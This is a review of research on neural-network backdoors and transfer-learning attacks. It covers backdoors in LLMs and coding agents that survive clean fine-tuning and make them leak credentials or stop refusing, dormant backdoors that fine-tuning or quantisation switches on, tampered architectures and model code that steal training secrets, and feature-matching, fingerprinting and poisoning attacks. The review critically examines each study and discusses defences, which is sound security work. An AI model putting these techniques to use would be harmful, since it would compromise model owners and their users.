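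On traffic signs, fine-tuning on 5% of the training images reduced an ordinary patch backdoor's success rate to 3.09% but left the resilient version's at 100%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate after fine-tuning was 3.14% with the flat region alone, 40.52% with the rehearsal alone, and 100% with both. A flat region is evidently not enough unless the model also sits well inside it.

The rule helps explain the combination. Early in the owner's fine-tuning, the resilient models had much smaller clean gradients than ordinary backdoored models, which made the inner product small whatever the angle. The gradients were presumably small because the attacker had already trained on clean images of the same kind. An owner with quite different data would start with larger gradients, but Pham and colleagues tested only images from the original collections.

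In their results, whether fine-tuning appears to remove a backdoor can also depend heavily on the learning rate. The ordinary traffic-sign backdoor that fell to 3.09% success at a learning rate of 0.01 kept 93.31% at 0.005. On a ten-class set of larger photographs, the higher rate cut an ordinary backdoor's success to 10.47%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 89.65% to 51.38%. The resilient version also weakened in that test but kept 76.54% success.

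### Backdoors that clean training reinforces

If the backdoor's gradients have a positive cosine with those of the owner's task, the owner's own training would maintain the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack based on this principle, called P-Trojan. The attacker searches for a trigger phrase whose gradients point in a similar direction to those of an ordinary task, in this case judging film reviews. The attacker then trains the backdoor in the usual way, here so that the model refuses to answer when the phrase appears.

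In the first comparison, an ordinary trigger made of rare words had a cosine of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on film reviews. P-Trojan's trigger had a cosine of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

The ordinary trigger doesn't appear to fit the rule, because its cosine of 0.20 is positive and clean training should therefore have strengthened that backdoor. The mismatch arises because the rule compares gradients with respect to the weights, whereas Cui and colleagues compared gradients with respect to the final layer's outputs. They did so because there are far fewer outputs than weights.

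The two cosines can have opposite signs. Take a single layer that computes y = Wa, where a is its input, and let g be the gradient of a loss with respect to y. The gradient with respect to W is then gaᵀ, and the inner product of the two weight gradients is

(g_bd · g_cl) × (a_bd · a_cl)

The published cosine measures only the first factor, which is positive. If the layer's inputs for triggered and clean text point in opposing directions, the second factor is negative, and so is the product. All the earlier layers also add their own terms. The figures of 0.20 and 0.60 therefore don't show whether clean training will strengthen or erode a backdoor. They may still rank triggers by how long they last, but two triggers are weak evidence for a ranking.

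A better comparison comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers compared P-Trojan with a trigger they had optimised for low backdoor loss without aligning any gradients. Both triggers worked 100% of the time at release. After clean fine-tuning on film reviews, P-Trojan still worked 100% of the time, while the other trigger worked 4% of the time. Perfect success at release is therefore a poor guide to whether a trigger will survive fine-tuning.

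Backdoors can also persist without alignment. One that the researchers inserted by editing weights directly worked only 53% of the time at release, but it still worked 54% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

Cui and colleagues next trained the P-Trojan model on mathematics and programming problems in three ways. First, they simply updated all the weights. Second, they used *replay*, in which the owner mixes in clean examples of the old task so that the model doesn't forget it. Third, they froze part of the model.

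| Training on mathematics and code | Attack success | Film-review accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| Full update with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Partial freezing | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Attack success was higher when the model retained more of its film-review skill. This makes sense because the attacker tied the backdoor to the film-review task, and replay keeps training the model on that task. The replayed reviews contained no triggers, so an owner could preserve the backdoor even by replaying clean data. Partial freezing also preserved it, as expected when many terms of the sum are zero, but the model then learned very little programming. Only the forgetting of old skills, normally a drawback of full fine-tuning, weakened the backdoor.

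### Strength and compatibility in coding agents

Developers usually turn a language model into an agent in two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate recordings of successful work. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that earn a high reward. Zhan and colleagues followed backdoors through both stages in coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A comment in a code file triggered the backdoor, which made the agent output a command that uploads a file of credentials.

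The tests covered an ordinary backdoor and a refined one that the attacker had trained further before release. The ordinary backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs at the start. The table gives the attack success rates after the owner's clean training.

| Model size | Ordinary, after supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Refined, after supervised fine-tuning | Refined, after reinforcement learning |
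|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so differences of one or two points mean little. Supervised fine-tuning erased most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Reinforcement learning used a hundredth of the learning rate and a twentieth as many updates, so the weights had much less opportunity to change. Its reward also depended only on the quality of the agent's solution to clean tasks, so it did not penalise behaviour that appears only with the trigger. In a separate test that put the trigger as early as possible in the task, the backdoor's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and Zhan and colleagues leave the cause open. They also cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger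 and colleagues, 2024), which found that backdoors can survive reinforcement learning intended to make a model safe.

To explain the first stage, Zhan and colleagues measured two properties of each backdoor at release. *Strength* is −log of the backdoor loss, so a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. *Compatibility* is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient, computed by dividing the inner product from the rule by the length of G_bd. Both gradients are taken with respect to the weights, so the sign has the same meaning as in the rule.

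The ordinary backdoors had negative compatibility at all three sizes, between −0.079 and −0.135, which is consistent with their erosion during fine-tuning. When variants had compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors still had a 23% success rate after fine-tuning, and the strongest had up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally survived better, with some exceptions.

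The refinement raised both properties and made compatibility slightly positive, between +0.001 and +0.024. Under the rule, clean training should then have helped the backdoor, but after supervised fine-tuning the refined versions worked on only 21% to 74% of triggered inputs. The researchers had measured compatibility only once, before training began, and on the attacker's data instead of the owner's. Gradients can change direction considerably over 3,000 updates, so a single measurement at release is a weak predictor of the outcome.

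Compatibility helped an attacker less when only the trigger could be adjusted. Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their agents and found 52% success after supervised fine-tuning, against 40% for an ordinary backdoor and 80% for their own method. These figures come from an earlier division of the data, in which the attacker's and owner's sets partly overlapped. In the main experiment, the ordinary backdoor on the same model succeeded only 20% of the time after fine-tuning, so the division of the data affected success roughly as much as the choice of attack.

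Fresh data weakened the backdoor much more than further training on the old data did. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 recordings brought the 7-billion-parameter model's ordinary backdoor from 20% to 17%. Switching to 4,871 new recordings then lowered it to 2%. Once a model fits its clean training data, the gradients from those data are small, so repeating them changes little. But the new recordings were of failed attempts, and the researchers didn't check whether the agent could still do its job afterwards.

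The largest model is a doubtful example of a stealthy attack, because inserting the backdoor cut the share of test problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. Anyone with the original model would notice that drop.

### Agents that kept nearly all of a backdoor

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found much higher persistence. They fine-tuned models with a backdoor that leaks a user's information to an outside server, using clean data for customer-service and web-browsing tasks. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded in over 90% of customer-service tasks and 100% of web tasks. The initial poisoning was heavy, with triggers in 50% of the customer-service model's training data and 25% of the web-browsing model's.

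Part of the gap may come from how the two groups counted successes. Boisvert and colleagues counted one if the agent leaked the information during a task, which can take many steps, whereas Zhan and colleagues scored a single response to each triggered input.

The choice of clean data probably matters too. For web browsing, the owner trained on the collection the attacker had poisoned, with the poisoned examples removed. Boisvert and colleagues consider this a strong defence because the model relearns the right behaviour in a familiar setting. But the rule suggests it could be a weak one, because the model already fits most of those examples, as LLaMA did when the attacker had the owner's training data.

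Reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks did not remove a similar backdoor from a customer-service agent. Attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%, while the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%. The agent could leak the data and still finish the task, so leaking did not reduce its reward.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu and colleagues used poisoned web text to plant a backdoor that also lasted through clean training. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, success was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts, so an agent that ran it in only 8% of independent attempts would score 93%. The measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it isn't comparable with the single-attempt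 figures above. Success also depended heavily on the trigger, falling from 92.7% with file paths containing a company's name to 10.5% with a string of rare characters.

Training aimed specifically at backdoors may not remove them either. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence in which the owner trains a harmless backdoor with a known trigger into the model to displace any unknown one. Across 115 experiments, this step erased about 56% of the original backdoors. When a model carried up to four backdoors at once, it erased about 36%. Unlearning the harmless backdoor afterwards removed almost all the remaining ones, so this second step seems essential.

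### Accuracy can recover while the backdoor remains

An owner with little data may retrain only the last layers, which might remove a backdoor that the attacker put in exactly those layers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, with an attack they call Sparse Backdoor. The attack leaves the feature layers of an image classifier unchanged and adds a small pattern to the weights of the final layers, along a secret direction and hidden under random noise. They prove that finding the pattern in the weights is as hard as a statistical problem for which no efficient method is known.

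The owner in the experiment fine-tuned the altered layers on about 500 clean images for CIFAR-10, 730 for house numbers and 390 for traffic signs. The table shows the average attack success rate before and after 20 passes through those images, for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

| Images | Small ConvNet | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% → over 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | 99.6% → over 99% |
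| House numbers | 75.5% → 71.1% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

The direction of the clean gradient likely explains what survived. Freezing can't explain it, because every weight the attacker had changed was trainable. For a neuron with weights w and clean input features x, the gradient with respect to w is a multiple of x, so clean training can move w only along clean features. The attacker's pattern lies along a direction s that is nearly at right angles to those features (x · s is close to zero), so training barely changes the part of w along s, while the rest of w changes freely.

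The same argument would predict that the attack survives in all nine cases, but it collapsed in two. The right angle is only approximate in a real network, and training also changes the other weights that pass the trigger's signal on to the output. The results also vary a lot between runs. The initial 75.0% for the small network on traffic signs is an average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

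Fine-tuning restored clean accuracy much more reliably than it removed the backdoor. Inserting the backdoor had lowered the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.2% to 74.1%, and a single pass of fine-tuning brought it back to 79.1%. Attack success was still over 99%, so an owner who judged the repair by accuracy would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

Choudhary and colleagues kept the feature layers fixed during this fine-tuning. Retraining them too would shift the features that the trigger produces and might break the attack, as retraining earlier layers did for the latent backdoor in the face model. But 500 images are very few for retraining a whole network.

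## Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on, and tampering outside the weights

The backdoors described so far worked as soon as the attacker released the model, and the owner's training determined how much of each backdoor survived. An attacker can also publish a model that is harmless as released but misbehaves after its new owner fine-tunes it on clean data, which makes retraining dangerous. Other attackers tamper with the network's design or the code that runs it, and updating the weights changes neither.

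### Rehearsing the owner's training

Fine-tuning is predictable enough for an attacker to rehearse, because most people use the same few training methods, often at default settings. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for a few steps on stand-in data and measures how the resulting model behaves. The attacker then adjusts the *original* weights so that the next rehearsal produces more of the unwanted behaviour, and repeats this many times. In symbols, the attacker looks for weights θ that minimise

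L_bad(F(θ)) + λ · D(θ, θ_clean)

Here F(θ) is the model after simulated fine-tuning, and L_bad is low when that model does what the attacker wants. D measures how much the released model's outputs differ from a clean model's, and λ weights that difference. The first-order rule in the previous section implies that the attacker wants a starting point where the clean and backdoor gradients point in similar directions but the backdoor is still too weak to show.

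Testing the base model before fine-tuning finds nothing, because the bad behaviour isn't there yet. Even a tester who knew the trigger would see normal outputs. Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers, finds nothing either. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) reports a suspicion score of 0.67 for a model with a dormant backdoor, compared with 0.78 for a clean model and 4.02 for a model with an ordinary backdoor.

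### Language models that change after fine-tuning

In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) applied the rehearsal method to three language models of up to 3 billion parameters, and named the attack FAB, for finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors. Each rehearsal was 50 steps on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They also added random noise to the weights during the attack's training so that the behaviour would emerge after many kinds of change.

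In one version, the fine-tuned model inserts the name "McDonald" into its answers as advertising, whatever the user asks. The released models did this in 0.3% of answers. After 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning, one of them, Phi-2, did it in 65.3% of answers when the training data were mathematics, 47.2% when they were programming and 43.8% when they were medical questions. With Alpaca-style data the figure was only 0.6%, probably because the model learns from those data to answer general questions normally.

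Another version of the attack makes the model stop refusing harmful requests once it is fine-tuned. The compromised 3-billion-parameter model complied with 3.1% of such requests as released and 92.1% after fine-tuning on medical questions. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals. Compliance in a clean copy rose from 4.4% to 22.5%, so the attack accounts for roughly 70 points of the compromised model's increase. A version that makes the model refuse ordinary requests worked less well, with a refusal rate of about 25% at most.

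The advertising attack's success depended heavily on how the user trained the model. The table shows average success rates over five runs on the 1-billion-parameter model. Unless the table lists a different setting, the user fully fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

| User's training | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
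| Standard settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate divided by five | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as strongly robust to these choices. This is fair for the number of steps, but using LoRA or modestly changing the learning rate removed most of the effect. Still, the standard settings are close to the defaults of a popular training library, which many users never change.

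The attacker doesn't need to guess the user's data. The attack was weakest when the rehearsal used the same dataset that the user later trained on, and the general-purpose Alpaca data gave the best results overall. The attack lowered some benchmark scores, by about ten points on one reasoning test for Phi-2. But one compromised model scored 48% in Galician, against 42% for its clean counterpart. Galician has few good models, so its speakers would have a reason to download this one. After fine-tuning, up to 92.3% of its answers contained advertising.

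### A backdoor that a few layers conceal

DeferBad, Shin and Park's attack on image classifiers, does not require the attacker to simulate the victim's fine-tuning. The attacker plants an ordinary backdoor, then retrains only some of the layers so that the model labels triggered images correctly. The other layers still respond to the trigger, but the retrained layers cancel that response.

Suppose the trigger adds 8 points to the target's score in the untouched layers and the retrained layers subtract 11. The net effect is −3, so the image keeps its correct label. If the owner's fine-tuning reduces the subtraction to 5, the net effect is +3 and the backdoor may work again. The owner's data contain no triggers, so fine-tuning does nothing to preserve the subtraction.

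Shin and Park tested three networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. As released, the models gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of triggered images. The user then fine-tuned them on 5,000 new images from the same collection, with four convolutional layers frozen. Attack success rose to 86–94% for a visible patch and 49–85% for a nearly invisible trigger.

The attack was less reliable on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The patch's success rate was 33% at best, and only 0.04% on EfficientNet. When the user trained all of EfficientNet's layers instead, the success rate was near 30%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, retraining fewer layers usually made the attack more successful, and in a few cases retraining more layers brought the success rate below 10%. Neither partial nor full fine-tuning therefore reliably keeps the backdoor dormant. Shin and Park did not test LoRA or other forms of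 PEFT.

The setting also favours the attacker, because the user kept the same classes and trained on similar images or on blurred, noisy and compressed ones. However, many people who fine-tune a base model have new classes and a new head.

### Vision encoders for a new task

An encoder is the part of a vision model that turns an image into features. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) attacks encoders whose owners fully fine-tune them for a different task. The attacker fine-tunes ten copies of the encoder and computes one faint pattern that pushes all of them towards the target class. The attacker then trains the encoder on the backdoor and the owner's likely task together, and afterwards trains it to stop responding to the pattern.

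| Encoder and new task | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 4.7% | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50, aerial scenes | 2.1% | 0.01% | 87.1% |
| CLIP, aerial scenes | 2.3% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50, tumour detection | 54.8% | 57.6% | 97.8% |
| CLIP, tumour detection | 39.7% | 12.9% | 73.3% |

The tumour figures can overstate the attack's success, because there are only two classes and images that truly belong to the target class, "no tumour", count as successes. A stricter measure counts only images that the trigger moves into the target class. On slides from a hospital outside the owner's training data, this stricter rate was 71.8% for ResNet-50 and 40.5% for DINOv2, a newer encoder.

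The accuracy column shows that, before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as guessing on the new tasks, or worse. A model that can't recognise aerial scenes won't reliably name the attacker's chosen scene either, so the attack's low success rates before fine-tuning are weaker evidence that the backdoor was concealed than they seem.

Jin and colleagues also tested LoRA once, on the house numbers. The attack succeeded 55.0% of the time, about the same as after full fine-tuning, although LoRA trained only 2.5% of the weights. A single run on a small network is weak evidence about PEFT in general.

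The attacker has to anticipate the owner's task and include the target class. A few thousand images similar to the owner's were enough, even when the owner had about 200 times as many, but they have to be closely similar. When the encoder was prepared for photographs of house numbers, the attack's success rate on the stricter measure was 45.2% after the owner trained on such photographs and 0.04% after the owner trained on handwritten digits. The attack also failed when the owner's data included correctly labelled copies of every image the attacker had poisoned, which would rarely happen by chance.

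Several defences reduced attack success only temporarily. Pruning a fine-tuned ResNet-50 cut attack success from 87% to 20%, but also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy, but attack success rose again to 48%. CLIP-Inspector, a detector for CLIP models, did much better, flagging all five compromised models and reducing attack success to 2.2%, with accuracy at 95%.

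In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues report a stronger result for an attacker who knows less about the owner's task. They rehearsed fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and tested the resulting CLIP model on five other collections. Attack success was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% after fine-tuning with LoRA. On one collection, it was also 96.5% after full fine-tuning, 94.1% after prompt tuning and 95.9% after training only the bias terms. The poisoned model got past all seven defences they tested.

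They say the attack needs no prior knowledge of the user's task. This slightly overstates the case, because the attacker must still name a target class that the task includes. In the experiments, the target was the first class of each collection. Still, the contrast with FAB under LoRA is large, since PEFT weakened one attack considerably and left the other almost unchanged. Whether PEFT activates a dormant backdoor therefore depends on what the attacker rehearsed.

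### When a frozen base stays dormant

A dormant backdoor stays dormant if nothing about the model changes, because the model computes exactly what it computed in testing. Freezing the weights does not guarantee that the backdoor stays dormant. Prompt tuning changes none of the inherited weights, yet it activated the backdoor that Li and colleagues had planted in CLIP.

Compressing a model can also switch on a backdoor. When Gloaguen and colleagues rounded the weights of their 1-billion-parameter advertising model to 4 bits each, it advertised in 91.8% of answers without any fine-tuning, compared with 0.4% at 8 bits. Owners who train LoRA adapters often store the frozen base at 4 bits to save memory (QLoRA), which could activate the behaviour before training begins.

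Some image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale features using running averages of the data. These averages normally keep updating during training even if the owner has frozen every weight. According to Shin and Park, these updates alone can reactivate a DeferBad backdoor. To freeze the base completely, the owner has to freeze the averages as well.

The effect of training a new head on a frozen base is harder to predict. The attacker concealed the backdoor in the old outputs, but the features may still respond to the trigger. If they do, a head trained on clean data could connect that response to the target class, much as with the latent backdoor. This is a real possibility for Poison-then-Hide, because the encoder has already learned the new task together with the backdoor. Jin and colleagues tested full fine-tuning and LoRA, so their results don't show whether it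 happens with a frozen base.

Because of this sensitivity to small changes, owners can also test the base before training by adding random noise to a copy of its weights and checking its behaviour, which takes little compute. Enough noise made FAB's advertising appear in 99.1% of answers. Testing again after fine-tuning is also worthwhile, since the behaviour appears within a few hundred steps. But these tests work because the advertising needs no trigger. In another version, the fine-tuned model advertised in 40% to 68% of answers when the prompt contained a keyword and in at most 0.4% otherwise. Someone who didn't know the keyword would probably find nothing, before or after training.

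### A trigger detector built into the network

Training from scratch discards every inherited weight, but people often keep the network's design. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put the backdoor there. They added a path that carries the original image past the early layers and feeds a trigger detector T into a later one, so that the network computes

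h(φ(x) + T(x))

The detector, a fixed calculation with no trainable weights, is designed to output zero on ordinary images and a large number when a small checkerboard appears in the corner. As long as it outputs zero, it doesn't affect clean training, whether the model's weights start from the attacker's values or from random ones. When the checkerboard appears, the large number overwhelms the features and the model gets the image wrong.

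The researchers compared this architectural backdoor with two backdoors in the weights. They first fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. One weight backdoor disappeared after a single pass through the data and the other faded slowly, while the architectural one remained. They then replaced all the weights with random ones and trained on a collection of faces. This removed both weight backdoors, but the network with the tampered design still fell to chance accuracy whenever the trigger appeared, an eightfold drop.

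The attacker doesn't know what weights the model will have after retraining, so in these tests the attack could make the model fail but couldn't make it output a particular wrong label. The detector has to stay inactive on ordinary images. If it often fires during training, the network can learn to subtract its output, and retraining then disables the backdoor.

The natural way to check for this attack is to inspect the network's design, because the attack needs a path from the raw input to a late layer. Such a path is easy to see in a simple network, but automatically designed networks can have wiring that few people could interpret. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of such attacks, notes that no mainstream benchmark labels malicious structures in detail, so it is hard to measure how well detectors find them or how completely a repair removes them.

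Attackers can tamper in the same way with a finished model's *computational graph*, the list of operations that a computer follows to run it. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, demonstrated this for the security company HiddenLayer on a small network that detects people in camera images. They added operations that check for a red square in the corner of the image and, if it is there, change the network's answer to "no person". The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images before and after clean fine-tuning, and it survived conversion to ONNX and TensorRT, two common formats for deployed models.

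For comparison, they trained an ordinary backdoor into the same network. A short run of clean fine-tuning cut its success rate from 73.8% to 35.7% but left the other backdoor untouched. The run had removed the ordinary backdoor completely, since even the original clean model missed the person in 36.2% of the triggered images. Longer training would therefore not weaken it further, contrary to what they suggest.

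Ring and Divyanshu tested only fine-tuning, but their check uses no trained weights, so it should also survive training from scratch with the same model definition. An owner who builds the network from a trusted implementation and loads only the weights would avoid the check. A diagram of the graph shows the extra branches, and HiddenLayer sells a scanner that flags them.

### Model code that copies secrets during training

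Many models come with their own code, which has to run before anyone can use the weights. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half required such code. An attacker who controls that code doesn't have to predict how fine-tuning will change the weights, because the code runs during fine-tuning.

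Their attack targets passwords, access keys and similar secrets in the owner's training data. The code recognises them by their format, adds hidden training updates that make the model memorise them, and keeps the reported loss looking normal. Once the owner puts the model online, the attacker can retrieve the secrets through ordinary queries. The attack works even if the training computer has no internet connection, so keeping the data on the owner's premises doesn't protect it. Tampered weights can also capture training data, but the weight-based method the researchers tried for comparison recovered none of these secrets.

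On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA, the attack recovered between 98.4% and 100% of the secrets in three datasets and reduced the model's performance by at most 3%. On medical questions, it recovered 100% after full fine-tuning and 90.4% after QLoRA. The secrets were artificial, and the researchers inserted them at a realistic density. At nearly twice that density, the recovery rate fell to 66.9%, though the attack still recovered 84.8% from an 8-billion-parameter model.

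The attack needs trainable weights in which to store the secrets. When Li and colleagues confined the hidden updates to the head, the model memorised nothing. With the last four layers it memorised 0.25% of the secrets, with the last eight 14.4%, and with the last fourteen 99.8%. Freezing all but the last few layers might therefore block the theft. But the attacker's code stayed within the limit in this experiment, and code with permission to run could presumably unfreeze layers. Differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any one record, stopped the attack but removed more than half the benefit of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues warn that malicious code could detect this defence too and turn it off.

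Training from scratch with the supplied code wouldn't help either, since the same instructions would run. Four code scanners raised no alerts, and two AI models missed the attack in all 30 of their audits. Manually tracing the training data through the code might expose the attack, as might monitoring how much each layer changes during training. The most direct defence is to refuse to run code that comes with a model and to use a trusted implementation of the same architecture, where one exists.

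## Attacks by people who know the frozen weights

A backdoor attacker has to alter the base model before the new owner downloads it. Other attackers can leave the base model untouched because they have the same published weights that the owner will freeze. They can use these weights to compute how the frozen layers will respond to any input, without seeing the finished downstream model.

### Matching another image's features

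Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, tested how far this knowledge gets an attacker. (This is not the group behind the backdoor that survives pruning.) The attacker starts with a source image x_s, perhaps a photograph of themselves, and a target image x_t, perhaps a photograph of an employee. T_K(x) stands for the features that the public base computes at layer K, the last frozen layer. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

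minimise ‖T_K(x′) − T_K(x_t)‖ subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

Here d measures the visible change to the source image, and P is the upper limit on d. The researchers chose a d that compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and is zero when they are identical. When they limited the pixel-by-pixel distance instead, equally successful attacks left tattoo-like marks on the faces.

The attacker uses gradient descent, as in training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. One pair of images took about two minutes on a single graphics card. The match carries over to the private model because that model's first K layers are T_K and, as with the latent backdoor, no later layer can separate two inputs with the same features. The match is only approximate, because P limits how much the attacker can change the image.

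The researchers trained four downstream models and attacked each with 1,000 images. A targeted attack succeeds if the model outputs the attacker's chosen class, and an untargeted one if it outputs any wrong class.

| Task | Layers the owner trained | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Last only | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | Last only | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
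| Traffic signs | Last 6 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | All 50 | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Attacks were more successful when more layers were frozen, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Each task used the training method that gave it the best accuracy, so the task, the network and the limit P changed along with the number of frozen layers.

Better evidence comes from attacking different layers of the same model. On traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer. Attacks on later layers did worse because the owner's training had changed the features, so the attacker was matching the wrong ones. Earlier layers were also harder to attack, since their features depend on fine details such as lines and edges, which are hard to imitate with a barely visible change. On faces, targeted attacks succeeded more than 88% of the time from layer 13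 onwards but only 1.2% of the time at layer 10 and earlier.

Full fine-tuning did not always help. Wang and colleagues built a classifier of ants and bees by following a tutorial for the PyTorch library. The targeted attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when they trained only the head and 87.4% when they trained everything. They attribute the small difference to a short training run at a low learning rate, which barely changed the weights. The task was also easy to attack because, with only two classes, any mistake gives the attacker's label.

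### Attacks without a picture of the target

Feature matching requires an image of the target, which an attacker trying to get past a fingerprint or voice check may not have. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, describe an attack that doesn't need one. The attacker creates an input that makes one feature very large and keeps the others near zero. If feature i has the value z, a linear head gives class c a score of about w_c,i · z, so the model predicts the class with the largest weight on that feature.

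Suppose two classes have weights of 0.02 and 0.01 on the feature. When the feature's value is 24, about the highest any feature reaches in an ordinary face photograph, the scores are 0.48 and 0.24, and the model is 56% confident in the first class. At 1,000, the scores are 20 and 10, and its confidence is above 99.99%.

In a face recogniser for five people, 87.8% of the crafted images triggered one of the five with over 99% confidence, compared with 12.6% of photographs of strangers. With 20 people, the attack's success rate was 79.2%. The attacker can't choose which person an image triggers, and triggering all five at least once took 48 attempts on average. But the same images work against any model with the same frozen base, so an attacker needs to prepare them only once.

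The attack puts no limit on how strange the image looks, so it is better suited to fooling automated checks than checks with a guard present. It also produces strange feature values, which make it easy to detect. The largest feature value that Rezaei and Liu saw in a normal face was 47. When they limited the attack to values of 50, its success rate fell almost to zero. They warn that such a cutoff would also reject some genuine faces. Adding an "unknown person" class helped much less, leaving the attack's success rate at 78.2% in their main comparison.

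*Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that changes the image only slightly and does not require the attacker to know the new classes or how many there are. The attacker uses the base model's original head in place of the new one and pushes the image towards another class to which the original head assigns a high probability. Against a frozen ImageNet model with a new head for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the attack raised the error rate from 22.1% to 66.2%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the weights.

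Wang and colleagues had tried a similar attack, but it fooled their downstream models less than 0.3% of the time. They attributed the low rate to the difference between the old and new classes. Their choice of attack probably mattered too, because it searches for the smallest change to the input that fools the old head, and such a change may hardly move the features. The attack in *Headless Horseman* could keep moving the features until the change to the input reached the permitted limit.

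An attacker can also ignore the heads and change an image so that its features point as far as possible from their original direction, as Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) do in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. With the public model DINOv2, one altered image could mislead both a classifier and a system that labels each region of the image. An attack designed for one of those tasks worked poorly on the other. One altered image can therefore cause errors in several products that share a frozen base.

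### Identifying the base model

These attacks work only if the attacker knows which base model the owner used. Wang and colleagues found a way to identify it from a service's confidence scores. If the owner trained only a linear head, the scores are W · T(x) + b, where T(x) is the frozen features and W and b are the head's weights and constants. For each candidate base, the attacker prepares an image for which that base's features are all close to zero. If the candidate is correct, the scores are close to b, whose entries are nearly equal, so the scores are unusually similar across classes.

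The researchers measured flatness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Across seven downstream models, the coefficient was at most 0.058 when the candidate was correct and at least 0.443 when it was wrong. The test even distinguished two releases of the same Google network. It failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, whose owners had trained more than the head.

An attacker can identify the base model even when the service hides its confidence scores. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, did so using only the labels the service returned. For each candidate base, they created pairs of images with nearly the same features, then counted how often the service gave both images in a pair the same label. The candidate with the most matches was the correct base for all 126 models with frozen features. Fifty pairs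 per candidate were enough, so testing seven candidates took 700 queries.

The method wrongly named a base for 5 of 18 models built on a base outside the candidate list and for 5 of 36 trained from scratch. Its accuracy also tended to fall as the owner fine-tuned more of the network, especially in networks with batch normalisation, whose running averages change during training. Chen and colleagues point out that the method also has a legitimate use, because investigators could trace which services inherited a base that turns out to be vulnerable.

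### Poisoning the new training data

An attacker who knows the frozen features can also interfere with the owner's training. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker contributes a training image whose label is correct, so a person who checks the data will accept it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, construct the image p by minimising

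‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

where f gives the frozen features, t is the image that the attacker wants misclassified, b is an ordinary image from another class, and β sets how closely p must resemble b. If t is a fish and b is a dog, p looks like the dog but has nearly the fish's features.

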